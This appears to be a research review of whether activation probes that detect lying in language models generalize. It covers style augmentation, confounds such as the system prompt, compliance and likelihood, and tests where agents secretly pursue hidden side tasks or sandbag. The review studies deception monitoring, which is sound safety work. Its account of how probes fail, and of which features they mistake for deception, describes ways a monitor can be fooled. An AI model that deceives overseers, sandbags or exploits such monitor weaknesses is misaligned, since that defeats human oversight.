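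The biggest limitation is that all eight styles are the same kind of change. Each is a conspicuous way of speaking, used to answer factual questions under instructions to be honest or to deceive. Even when the test style is unseen, the probe has been trained on data in which style varies. The test therefore provides little evidence about kinds of change that were absent from the training data, such as a much longer conversation or a lie that nobody asked for.

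### What did the probes detect?

Kumar labels an answer deceptive if the system prompt told the model to deceive. But models sometimes answered correctly anyway, and 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive may not have been deceptive.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the instruction and the behavior agree when both instructions are equally common:

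agreement = ½[(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)],

where *d* is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. If Kumar's models never lied under the honest prompt, *d*(honest) is 0 and *d*(deceptive) is between 0.59 and 0.71, so the labels match the actual lies only about 80% to 86% of the time.

This makes the near-perfect scores suspicious. If 35 of every 100 answers under the deceptive prompt are true, a probe that responds only to actual lies would score the 65 lies above all the honest answers. It would score the 35 true answers about the same as the honest ones, so they would rank higher in only about half of their comparisons. The probe's AUROC on Kumar's labels would be about 0.65 + 0.35/2 = 0.825. If the share of true answers ranged from 29% to 41%, the AUROC would range from about 0.86 down to 0.80.

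Kumar's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, so they must also have given high scores to true answers when the model had been told to lie. Kumar's breakdown supports this, because the correct answers did not affect the AUROC. If models answered correctly about as often in the other styles, the same reasoning applies to the AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983. The added styles seem to have made the probes better at detecting which instruction the model had received.

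That could still be useful, because an instruction to lie may produce an intention to lie, and a model can intend to lie and fail. But the probe may instead be detecting a trace of the prompt. Kumar acknowledges this and calls for tests on deception that no system prompt requested.

Jayabahu shows that a probe can detect such an instruction even when the reply contains no lie. In his experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For one test, he inserted replies that did not mention the value, so they could be neither true nor false. Probes still detected whether the model had been told to deceive, with scores between 0.989 and 1.000.

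Jayabahu tested similar probes on data where neither the conversations nor the instruction wordings had appeared in training, and the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. Those probes had trained on three wordings, so a little variety did not guarantee near-perfect scores on a new one. They also had 40% fewer training examples, which may explain part of the drop.

Probes trained on instructions tend to do best when the test defines deception the same way. Bajwa and Poesio tested theirs on AI Liar, a collection in which honest and deceptive examples have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95. On role-playing scenarios, where the content of the answer determines whether it is deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706. Model size may have contributed, since a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.964 on role-playing.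 But size doesn't always solve the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues tested another probe of this type on Gemma 3 27B, the larger of the models for which Kumar varied the styles. Its score fell from 0.982 to 0.201 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

### Do the probes work on other kinds of deception?

Kumar had two more datasets. One used role-playing scenarios to lead the model to deceive. The other came from MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to the others.

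One possible reason was that different kinds of deception are easiest to read in different layers. Kumar checked this on the two largest models by retraining the probes on the old dataset at the layer that worked best for the new one. This lowered the scores by 0.048 and 0.028, and left gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 unexplained. Kumar concludes that the models represent the different kinds of deception in different ways.

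That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the style results. Moving a probe to another layer rules out a poor choice of layer as the cause, but the probe is still trained on a single dataset. By Kumar's own account, a probe trained on narrow data can miss a signal that is present. The poor transfer between datasets might therefore have the same cause as the poor transfer between styles.

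Kumar could have tested this by running the style-augmented probes on the role-playing and MASK data. Higher scores there would suggest that training on varied styles had made the probes less dependent on incidental features in general. If the scores didn't change, the training probably helped only with style. Published descriptions of the study don't mention such a test, so the 0.98 applies only to factual questions with prompted lies.

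Kumar also used principal component analysis to examine how the signal is arranged in the activations. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction along which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on. A classifier that used only the first direction scored between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. With the first five directions, it scored between 0.91 and 0.99, and with the first 50, it scored at least 0.994.

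Kumar takes this as evidence against the idea that deception is a single direction. The analysis shows that the most useful direction combines several major patterns of variation. It doesn't rule out detecting deception with a single direction, since an ordinary linear probe projects the activations onto one direction, given by its weights, and scored at least 0.998 on plain text. The probes were not simply measuring the model's uncertainty about its next word, because removing the part of the signal that varied with this uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

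Many different directions may work almost equally well on the same training data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) counted the directions that encoded deception by removing them from the activations one after another. They found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. This would help explain Kumar's results, because training on plain text does little to favor a direction that also works on pirate-style text, while examples in other styles rule out some of the directions that don't.

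Researchers can also try to choose better directions without adding training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each principal component and judge whether the component represented deception in a way that should transfer. Training a probe on only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and an ideal selection of components on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of its training data.

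### What have similar experiments found?

As of December 2026, Kumar's style experiment appears to have no published replication. Later papers cite it, and Jayabahu describes it as showing that style augmentation repairs a probe. The direct evidence comes from two models in one family and one reported division of eight styles. Several experiments have varied other aspects of a probe's training data, with mixed results.

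Jayabahu reports the largest improvement. He used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to tell allies a secret value and lie about it to rivals, then trained probes to read the true value from the model's activations. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

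With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe can learn either one, whereas with rivals they differ. But the second probe also had about twice as many examples and had trained on the same kind of conversation used in the test. Its score shows that the right training data can resolve an ambiguity, but it doesn't show that variety prepares a probe for something new. Kumar's added styles didn't resolve the corresponding ambiguity, because the deceptive label still went with the instruction to deceive in every style.

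In one version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu trained a probe on two question templates for this version and tested it on two others, where it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 in the later layers. As with Kumar's styles, the new templates were similar to the old ones, since they required the same reasoning.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play deceptive and honest roles, and subtracted its average activations for the honest roles from those for the deceptive ones. An existing version of this method used eight deceptive and seven honest roles. It did badly on lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, so they added four roles in which the model falsely denies knowledge and six honest counterparts.

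The wider set ranked those lies better, but mainly because of their wording. The difference between the new deceptive and honest roles flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know," whether or not the reply was true. Across all the lies tested on this model, the gain from the ten new roles was no larger than random roles could produce. Asking the characters more varied questions did not help either.

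They also trained an ordinary probe on several deception datasets and tested it on one they had left out. It did about as well as the role-play method (scores of 0.915 and 0.917), but only when they excluded the dataset of hazardous questions. Pooling datasets therefore seemed to work for fairly familiar kinds of lies but less well for the most unusual one.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment, in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data, which differ in subject or format. In many of the conversations, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says yes or no. Both answers appear after honest first replies and after deceptive ones, so neither the first reply nor the word *yes* is enough by itself to show whether the final answer is false.

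The resulting probes worked in settings very different from their training data. One test used SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent carries out a normal task while secretly working on another. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The agents had been instructed to pursue the secret task, but the steps they took before starting on it counted as innocent. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

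In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is much better evidence than Kumar's that a probe can learn something about falsehood itself, because the probe could not have told the denials apart by their text.

It is weaker evidence that variety itself helps. Scores on SHADE-Arena rose as Hollinsworth and colleagues added examples, but they drew equally from all 28 families each time, so the improvement doesn't show whether adding families would help. Their best probes were also small neural networks that read many tokens and layers, whereas Kumar used a linear probe on one token in one layer.

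Hollinsworth and colleagues also made the test data look more like the training data. After each action by an agent, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes," and subtracted one score from the other. If an unusual style raised both scores equally, the subtraction would cancel its effect, even if that style was absent from the probe's training data.

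The question still had to suit the situation. In BashArena, another test with secret tasks, the agents worked longer and general questions caused false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore asked specifically about a hidden side task. Someone monitoring an agent in ordinary use would have to choose the question without knowing what the agent might be hiding.

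## When does augmentation carry over to a change it did not include?

The styles Kumar added helped probes handle new styles, but the roles Al Zami and colleagues added helped no more than random roles could have. For a linear probe, a short calculation shows what a new style must share with the training styles for the benefit to carry over.

For a style *s*, such as slang, the vector **D**ₛ is the average activation over deceptive replies in that style minus the average over honest ones. The probe multiplies activations by its weights **w**, so deceptive replies in that style score higher than honest ones by **w** · **D**ₛ on average.

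Individual replies vary around these averages. Suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one then has a mean of **w** · **D**ₛ and a standard deviation of √2 σ, because the variances of the two scores add up. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

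AUROC = Φ(**w** · **D**ₛ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A gap of 3σ between the class averages gives Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.983. No gap gives 0.5, and a negative gap gives less than 0.5. Real activations aren't exactly normal, and σ can differ between styles, so the formula is only an approximation.

### Good rankings with a bad threshold

The formula depends on the gap between the classes, not on the overall level of the scores. If pirate speech raises the score of every reply by the same amount, the AUROC within that style stays the same, but a threshold chosen on plain text can fail badly.

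Suppose the gap is 3σ, and a developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies in plain text. The threshold is then 2.33σ above the honest average. The table shows the results for styles that raise or lower every score by 2σ.

| Effect of the style | AUROC within the style | Honest replies flagged | Deceptive replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Raises every score by 2σ | 0.983 | 37% | 99.6% |
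| Lowers every score by 2σ | 0.983 | under 0.001% | 9% |

Pooling the replies across styles can reveal this problem, but averaging a separate AUROC for each style, as Kumar did, cannot. If half of the replies were in plain text and half in the style that raises scores, the pooled AUROC would be about 0.93, because some honest replies in the second style would score higher than lies in plain text.

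*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* found that classifiers kept their AUROC on images from new sites, but the balance between missed cases and false alarms at a preset threshold varied substantially. Realigning the scores using unlabeled images from the new site largely fixed this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal signals to flag harmful prompts. It found that thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often caused too many false alarms on real users' prompts. A shift in scores may also partly explain why Cooney and colleagues' threshold failed on models trained to lie, although the AUROC fell there too.

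### Which new styles will work?

Suppose a probe works on each of its training styles, so that **w** · **D**₁, **w** · **D**₂ and so on are all positive. Now take a new style whose difference vector is a non-negative combination of the old ones:

**D**(new) = *a*₁**D**₁ + *a*₂**D**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**D**ₙ,

where none of the *a*'s is negative and at least one is positive. Multiplying both sides by **w** gives

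**w** · **D**(new) = *a*₁(**w** · **D**₁) + *a*₂(**w** · **D**₂) + … + *a*ₙ(**w** · **D**ₙ).

No term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive and the probe does better than guessing on the new style. If the *a*'s add to at least 1, the gap is at least as large as the smallest gap among the training styles. If they add to less, the probe may do worse. For example, halving a gap of 3σ lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.86.

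An example with two activations shows how augmentation can affect other styles. Within each class, each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so σ is the length of **w**. A probe trained only on formal text, where **D** = (3, 1), would learn weights proportional to (3, 1). Adding slang, where **D** = (3, −1), makes the second activation useless on average, and by symmetry the weights become proportional to (1, 0).

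| Style | **D** | AUROC, trained on formal text | AUROC, trained on formal text and slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | (3, 1) | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Slang | (3, −1) | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| Poetic (new to both) | (2, 2) | 0.963 | 0.921 |
| Pirate (new to both) | (−0.5, 3) | 0.631 | 0.362 |

The probe trained on both styles still does well on poetic text, even though no non-negative combination of the training vectors gives (2, 2), which equals 4/3 of the formal vector minus 2/3 of the slang one. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. This probe does well as long as the first number in **D** is positive.

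On pirate text, that number is negative and the probe does worse than guessing. The activations still contain the information, since a probe with weights (−0.5, 3) would score 0.984. A single probe with weights (1, 1) would even handle all four styles fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.98, 0.84, 0.98 and 0.89 in the order of the table. But nothing in the formal and slang examples would lead training to choose those weights.

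Adding slang to the training data improved the probe's results on slang but worsened them on both new styles. The probe learned to ignore an activation that was unreliable in the training data but useful in the new styles. So even in this simple model, more varied training data doesn't always help with a new style.

Some combinations of styles are also impossible for any linear probe to handle. If **D** in one style points exactly opposite to **D** in another, any weights that work on the first will fail on the second. More generally, some linear probe will beat guessing on every style in a collection unless some weighted average of their difference vectors is zero.

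Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, so a new style's **D** will almost never be an exact combination of four or five others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes a similar point about individual examples. It defines extrapolation as predicting outside the convex hull of the training examples (the set of all their weighted averages), and notes that generalizing with high-dimensional data always requires it. For a probe, the part of the new **D** that the training styles don't account for is harmless if it is at right angles to **w**, as with the extra (0, 2) that turns (2, 0) into the poetic (2, 2). It causes failure only when it lowers the gap by more than the familiar part raises it.

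A different training algorithm may not help much. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, studied test data that reweights the groups in the training data. They proved that extrapolating beyond those groups is computationally much harder than interpolating between them. They also proved that ordinary training, or a version of it with added noise, is as good as any method in the worst case.

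*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a real case like the pirate example. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading. Probes trained directly on those two datasets scored 0.869 and 0.936, even though they could use only the 100 main components of the role-playing activations. So those components contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

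The role-playing data could also have produced a much better direction. When the researchers used labeled examples from the new datasets to choose about 15 of the 100 components, but still learned the weights from the role-playing data alone, the scores rose to 0.832 and 0.929. When a language model chose the components without data from those datasets, as described earlier, the scores rose only to 0.662 and 0.881.

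### Distorted images

Researchers in image recognition had studied the same question years earlier. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs and chairs. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but often failed on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise randomly changes the brightness of every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise.

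Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every kind except uniform noise and another on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on everything they were trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues showed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that training on noise could carry over to other corruptions after all. They fine-tuned an existing network on a mix of clean images and images with random noise. Its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on blur, weather effects and digital distortions, none of which were in the added data. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise.

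Training with several noise levels gave 45.2%, less than training with the best single level, so the improvement here did not depend on variety. However, that single level was stronger than any of the levels in the mix, which may explain why it did better.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the similarity between an augmentation and a test distortion explains much of whether training carries over. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes, such as shifting an image or altering its colors. For each combination, they used a network's internal features to measure the distance between the average effect of each test distortion and the nearest augmented example. Error on a distortion tended to be lower when that distance was smaller. The rank correlation between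 distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions.

Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something that looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on motion blur without having seen any. Leaving a named distortion out of the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that it is new to the network, because another distortion may resemble it. The same could be true of Kumar's unseen styles.

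Mintun and colleagues then created 30 more distortions and chose the ten least like those in the standard test, ImageNet-C. They adjusted their strength so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives error rates and how much each method reduced error compared with ordinary training.

| Training method | Error, standard distortions | Error, dissimilar distortions | Reduction, standard | Reduction, dissimilar |
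|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Random artistic styles | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix (layered mixtures of simple changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (changes made inside a network) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

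Every method still helped on the dissimilar distortions, but by less. Patches of noise and AugMix did equally well on the standard test, but on the dissimilar distortions AugMix kept 60% of its benefit, compared with only 12% for the patches. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad methods do better because they are more likely to produce something similar to a new distortion. Even a few similar examples can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of blur and noise, the error on noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained noise.

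Keeping some examples close to the originals may also matter. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found that all the compared methods that kept such examples improved overall robustness. Style augmentation for images, which produced none, did not improve it. Kumar's mixture included plain text, so it also kept some examples close to the originals.

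Image models have improved greatly since 2018. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that the huge web image collections used to train recent models already contain blur and most other standard distortions. They therefore invented six artificial ones, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best human participants, but training directly on the new distortions still made a large difference. One large model's accuracy across the six ranged from 24.6% to 88.2% before this training and from 67.4% to 97.8% after it.

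A language model was probably trained on plenty of slang and pirate speech too, so its activations may represent deception usefully in all of these styles. But a probe learns its direction only from its own labeled examples, so the model's broad training doesn't ensure that this direction will work in every style.

### Edits that change the label

Counterfactually augmented data is the reverse of style augmentation. People make a small edit that changes the label and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. If two children are eating a pizza, it follows that they are eating something. Changing *eating* to *drinking* in the second sentence makes it a contradiction. The other words are the same in both versions, so they can't help the classifier separate the labels, just as shared passages could not identify a Bible translation.

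Some of those other words matter, though. Changing *two children* to *three children* would also create a contradiction, but training on edits to verbs alone gives a classifier no reason to use numbers. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyzes this problem in a linear model with several true signals and a confound. The model learns to ignore the confound if the edits change all the true signals, but if they change only some, it also learns to ignore the other true signals.

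Augmentation can make the result worse. Suppose the true signal and the confound are equally strong, and the edits cover a quarter of the true signal, measured by the squared distance between the class averages. On data where the confound no longer predicts the label, the average squared deviation from the ideal model's output is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on different types of edit, always using 1,400 examples. The table shows its accuracy on each type.

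| Training examples | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without edited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same type of edit but did worse than training on ordinary data for the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases carried over better, probably because replacing a phrase can involve many kinds of change.

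Joshi and He also added types of edit one at a time while keeping the number of examples fixed. Accuracy on a separate collection rose with the number of types. This is good evidence that variety helps, since the gain could not have come from more data. But with more than about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better than edited data. An earlier study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), also found that adding edited data had no advantage over using the same total amount of ordinary data.

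The edits strengthened an existing confound between negation and contradiction, because people often create a contradiction by adding a word such as *not*. On examples where a negated sentence was not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data.

Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs resemble a single type of edit, replacing an honest system prompt with a deceptive one. If a model's activations differ when it lies without being told to, nothing in those pairs would train a probe to use that difference.

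### What would full invariance require?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an exact definition of what augmentation tries to achieve. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if its style had been *z* and everything else had been the same. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to style if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

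for every pair of styles *z* and *z*′. This is a much stronger requirement than a high AUROC in every style. A probe whose scores all rise by 2σ in pirate speech fails it, however well it ranks the replies.

Nobody can observe the same reply arising naturally in two styles, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a condition that researchers can check on ordinary data, and found that the right one depends on how the data arose.

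In many deception datasets, a system prompt tells the model to lie or be honest before it replies, so the label comes first and influences the text. An invariant probe's scores must then have the same distribution in every style, separately for lies and for honest replies.

In other datasets, someone reads the text and then decides on the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where the review's tone is supposed not to matter. Book reviewers might be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers might also vote more generously, which would link tone to votes through the type of product. An invariant classifier's scores must then have the same distribution for every tone when reviews with different labels are pooled. If tone has no bearing on the votes and the link comes only from how researchers selected the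 reviews, they must compare scores within each label, as before.

Enforcing the wrong condition can harm a probe. Suppose system prompts determine the labels, and 80% of the slang replies but only 20% of the formal ones are lies. A perfect probe scores lies higher, so it will give slang replies higher scores on average. Forcing the two styles to have the same overall score distribution would make that probe less accurate, while matching the scores separately among lies and among honest replies would not.

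Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews by adding a training penalty for differences between the distributions. In one experiment, they linked the spelling of *the* and *a* to the review's rating, then switched the spellings in the test reviews. The switch changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the right penalty. With the wrong penalty it changed at least 2.8%, and getting it that low reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the change it was supposed to ignore. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used a similar penalty to stop a model that scores chatbot answers from favoring answers of a particular length.

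Even the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose two honest replies score 1 and 3 in plain text, but 3 and 1 in slang. The distribution of scores is the same in both styles, although each reply's score changes.

Augmentation avoids this gap by producing several versions of the same reply, so researchers can compare their scores directly. But it covers only the styles someone thought to include, and rewriting usually changes more than style. When Khan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite text in a neutral style, the rewrites also lost some of the meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes the same risk when editing answers to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. It adds pairs labeled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore features that the edits changed by accident.

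Ordinary training on augmented data also rewards a probe for labeling each example correctly, not for giving two versions of the same example equal scores. A probe can classify both versions of a lie correctly and still give one a much higher score. Developers could add a penalty for such differences, but it would apply only to the versions they have.

For some behaviors, such as flattery, complete invariance to style would be a mistake. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier cannot use any part of the text that the unwanted factor influences, even if that part is useful in every setting.

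## When one confound is removed, do others remain?

A probe that ignored style completely could still rely on the system prompt, the topic or anything else that correlated with the label in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes for such confounds, using models playing characters with false beliefs.

They used three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) and 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. The system prompt described the character but never told the model what to answer. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character, for a total of 8,916 answers.

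Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting which prompt came before. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues ran a shared-persona test, in which the true answers also followed the character prompt, so that the same conspiracy theorist affirms the Moon landing in one example and denies it in the other.

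On Llama, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The two tests used the same false answers with the same prompts and differed only in the prompt before the true answers, so an unfamiliar kind of lie can't explain these drops.

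The probes might have failed because the model had not written the true answers in character. But the same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, which made the false answers the ones out of place.

### Likelihood, belief and obedience

Like the honest examples in a probe's training data, a true answer is usually the one the model is more likely to give. It also tends to fit the beliefs of the character the model is playing and to comply with the model's instructions. The shared-persona test reverses all three links with truth, so von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each.

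In the likelihood test, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the answers are wrong, so a wrong answer to the next question is more likely than the right one. In the persona-belief test, according to the system prompt, a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply may agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the answer must be in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in parentheses, as (13), and an incorrect one appears in the required format, as [11].

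The table gives the AUROC on Llama for six of the earlier probes and a new one. A high score means the probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Training data | Original test | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
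| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| True and false facts, plus instructed wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

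On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank a wrong number in the right brackets above the right number in the wrong brackets. The exception was the probe built from a single question about being deceptive, but it had ranked most answers backwards in the original test. The earlier probes missing from the table scored 0.07 or less on compliance.

The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt barely changed in the shared-persona test, presumably because the prompt couldn't help it tell the replies apart during training. But it had the lowest compliance score of any probe, so matching the prompts had removed one confound and left another.

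The same training data can also produce different confounds in different models. This probe's compliance score was 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. A developer therefore can't tell from the training data alone what a probe will rely on.

### Training on instructions to give wrong answers

As a remedy, Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which obeying the instruction means saying something false. For example, the system prompt might instruct the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled honest and "No" deceptive. The instruction also makes the false answer far more likely, so these examples reverse two of the confounds.

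The rest of the training data consisted of requests to state a fact, each followed by a true or false statement, with half of the statements negated. In these examples, the true statement was also the one that obeyed the request. The three formats had equal weight, so a rule that equated obedience with honesty would still have been right on two-thirds of the training examples. A rule based on truth would have been right on all of them, which gave it an advantage in training.

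On Llama, adding these examples raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.976 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Von Klinski and colleagues say that the perfect scores on the three confound tests are not very surprising, since they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The shared-persona score is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

The new probe was less reliable on Gemma 3, where it averaged 0.900 in the shared-persona test and 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. On all three models, its lowest score came from a fictional character. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. They tested only single replies, so it is also unclear how well the probe would work when a model drifts into a character during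 a long conversation.

### Passing every test and still failing

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe separated true from false answers perfectly in the original test. It also passed all three confound tests, with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990. A developer who ran only those four tests would have had good reason to trust the probe, but it scored 0.171 in the shared-persona test.

Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other, unidentified confounds probably remain. One candidate is whether an answer is in character. A flat-earther who calls the Earth round has, in a sense, lied. The test with Nora might not reveal this problem, because her prompt gives her one odd belief and leaves the model free to contradict it.

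The known confounds could also explain the failure if the probe adds them together. Suppose truth contributes 1.5 to a probe's score, and likelihood, persona belief and compliance each contribute 1 when they agree with truth and −1 when they oppose it. A test that reverses one of them and makes the others uninformative leaves a score of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe passes. The shared-persona test reverses all three and leaves 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the probe fails. Tests that reverse two or three known confounds together could show whether this happened.

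Jayabahu gives a simpler example of how little we can sometimes conclude from a perfect score. In his game, a model tells an ally a secret value and lies about it to a rival. He trained two probes on conversations with allies, and only the system prompt differed between the two training sets. On one set of new conversations, both probes read the value correctly every time the model was talking to an ally. When it was talking to a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

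### Lies that look exactly like honest answers

Removing a confound can also expose another one in the test itself. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) took six probes trained on other data and tested them on these denials. At the deeper of two layers, all six scored between 0.12 and 0.19, while a probe trained on half of the denials scored 0.95 on the other half.

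The second result is weaker evidence than it seems that the information was there and the other probes missed it. Al Zami and colleagues found that on Llama's version of the data, a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916. Most of the honest replies claim to know the answer, so a probe can do well here by recognizing denials, whether or not they are lies.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. The middle 95% of scores from random directions extended up to 0.733, so the role-play directions could have scored this well by chance.

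They then built a direction specifically for knowledge. They compared activations on questions the model could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, such as private details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the range for random directions. It also beat the random range clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

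Even with the wording fixed, the questions still differed. A classifier that read only the text could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Using more closely matched questions reduced this to 86% and gave almost the same direction, which is reassuring. But the lies and honest denials in the test also followed different questions, so the direction may partly reflect subject matter.

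### Could the same training data give a better probe?

When a probe fails on a new dataset, its training data may still contain a direction that works. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found such directions for concealed insider trading and sandbagging by training on only a few components of role-playing activations. However, choosing those components required labeled examples from the new datasets.

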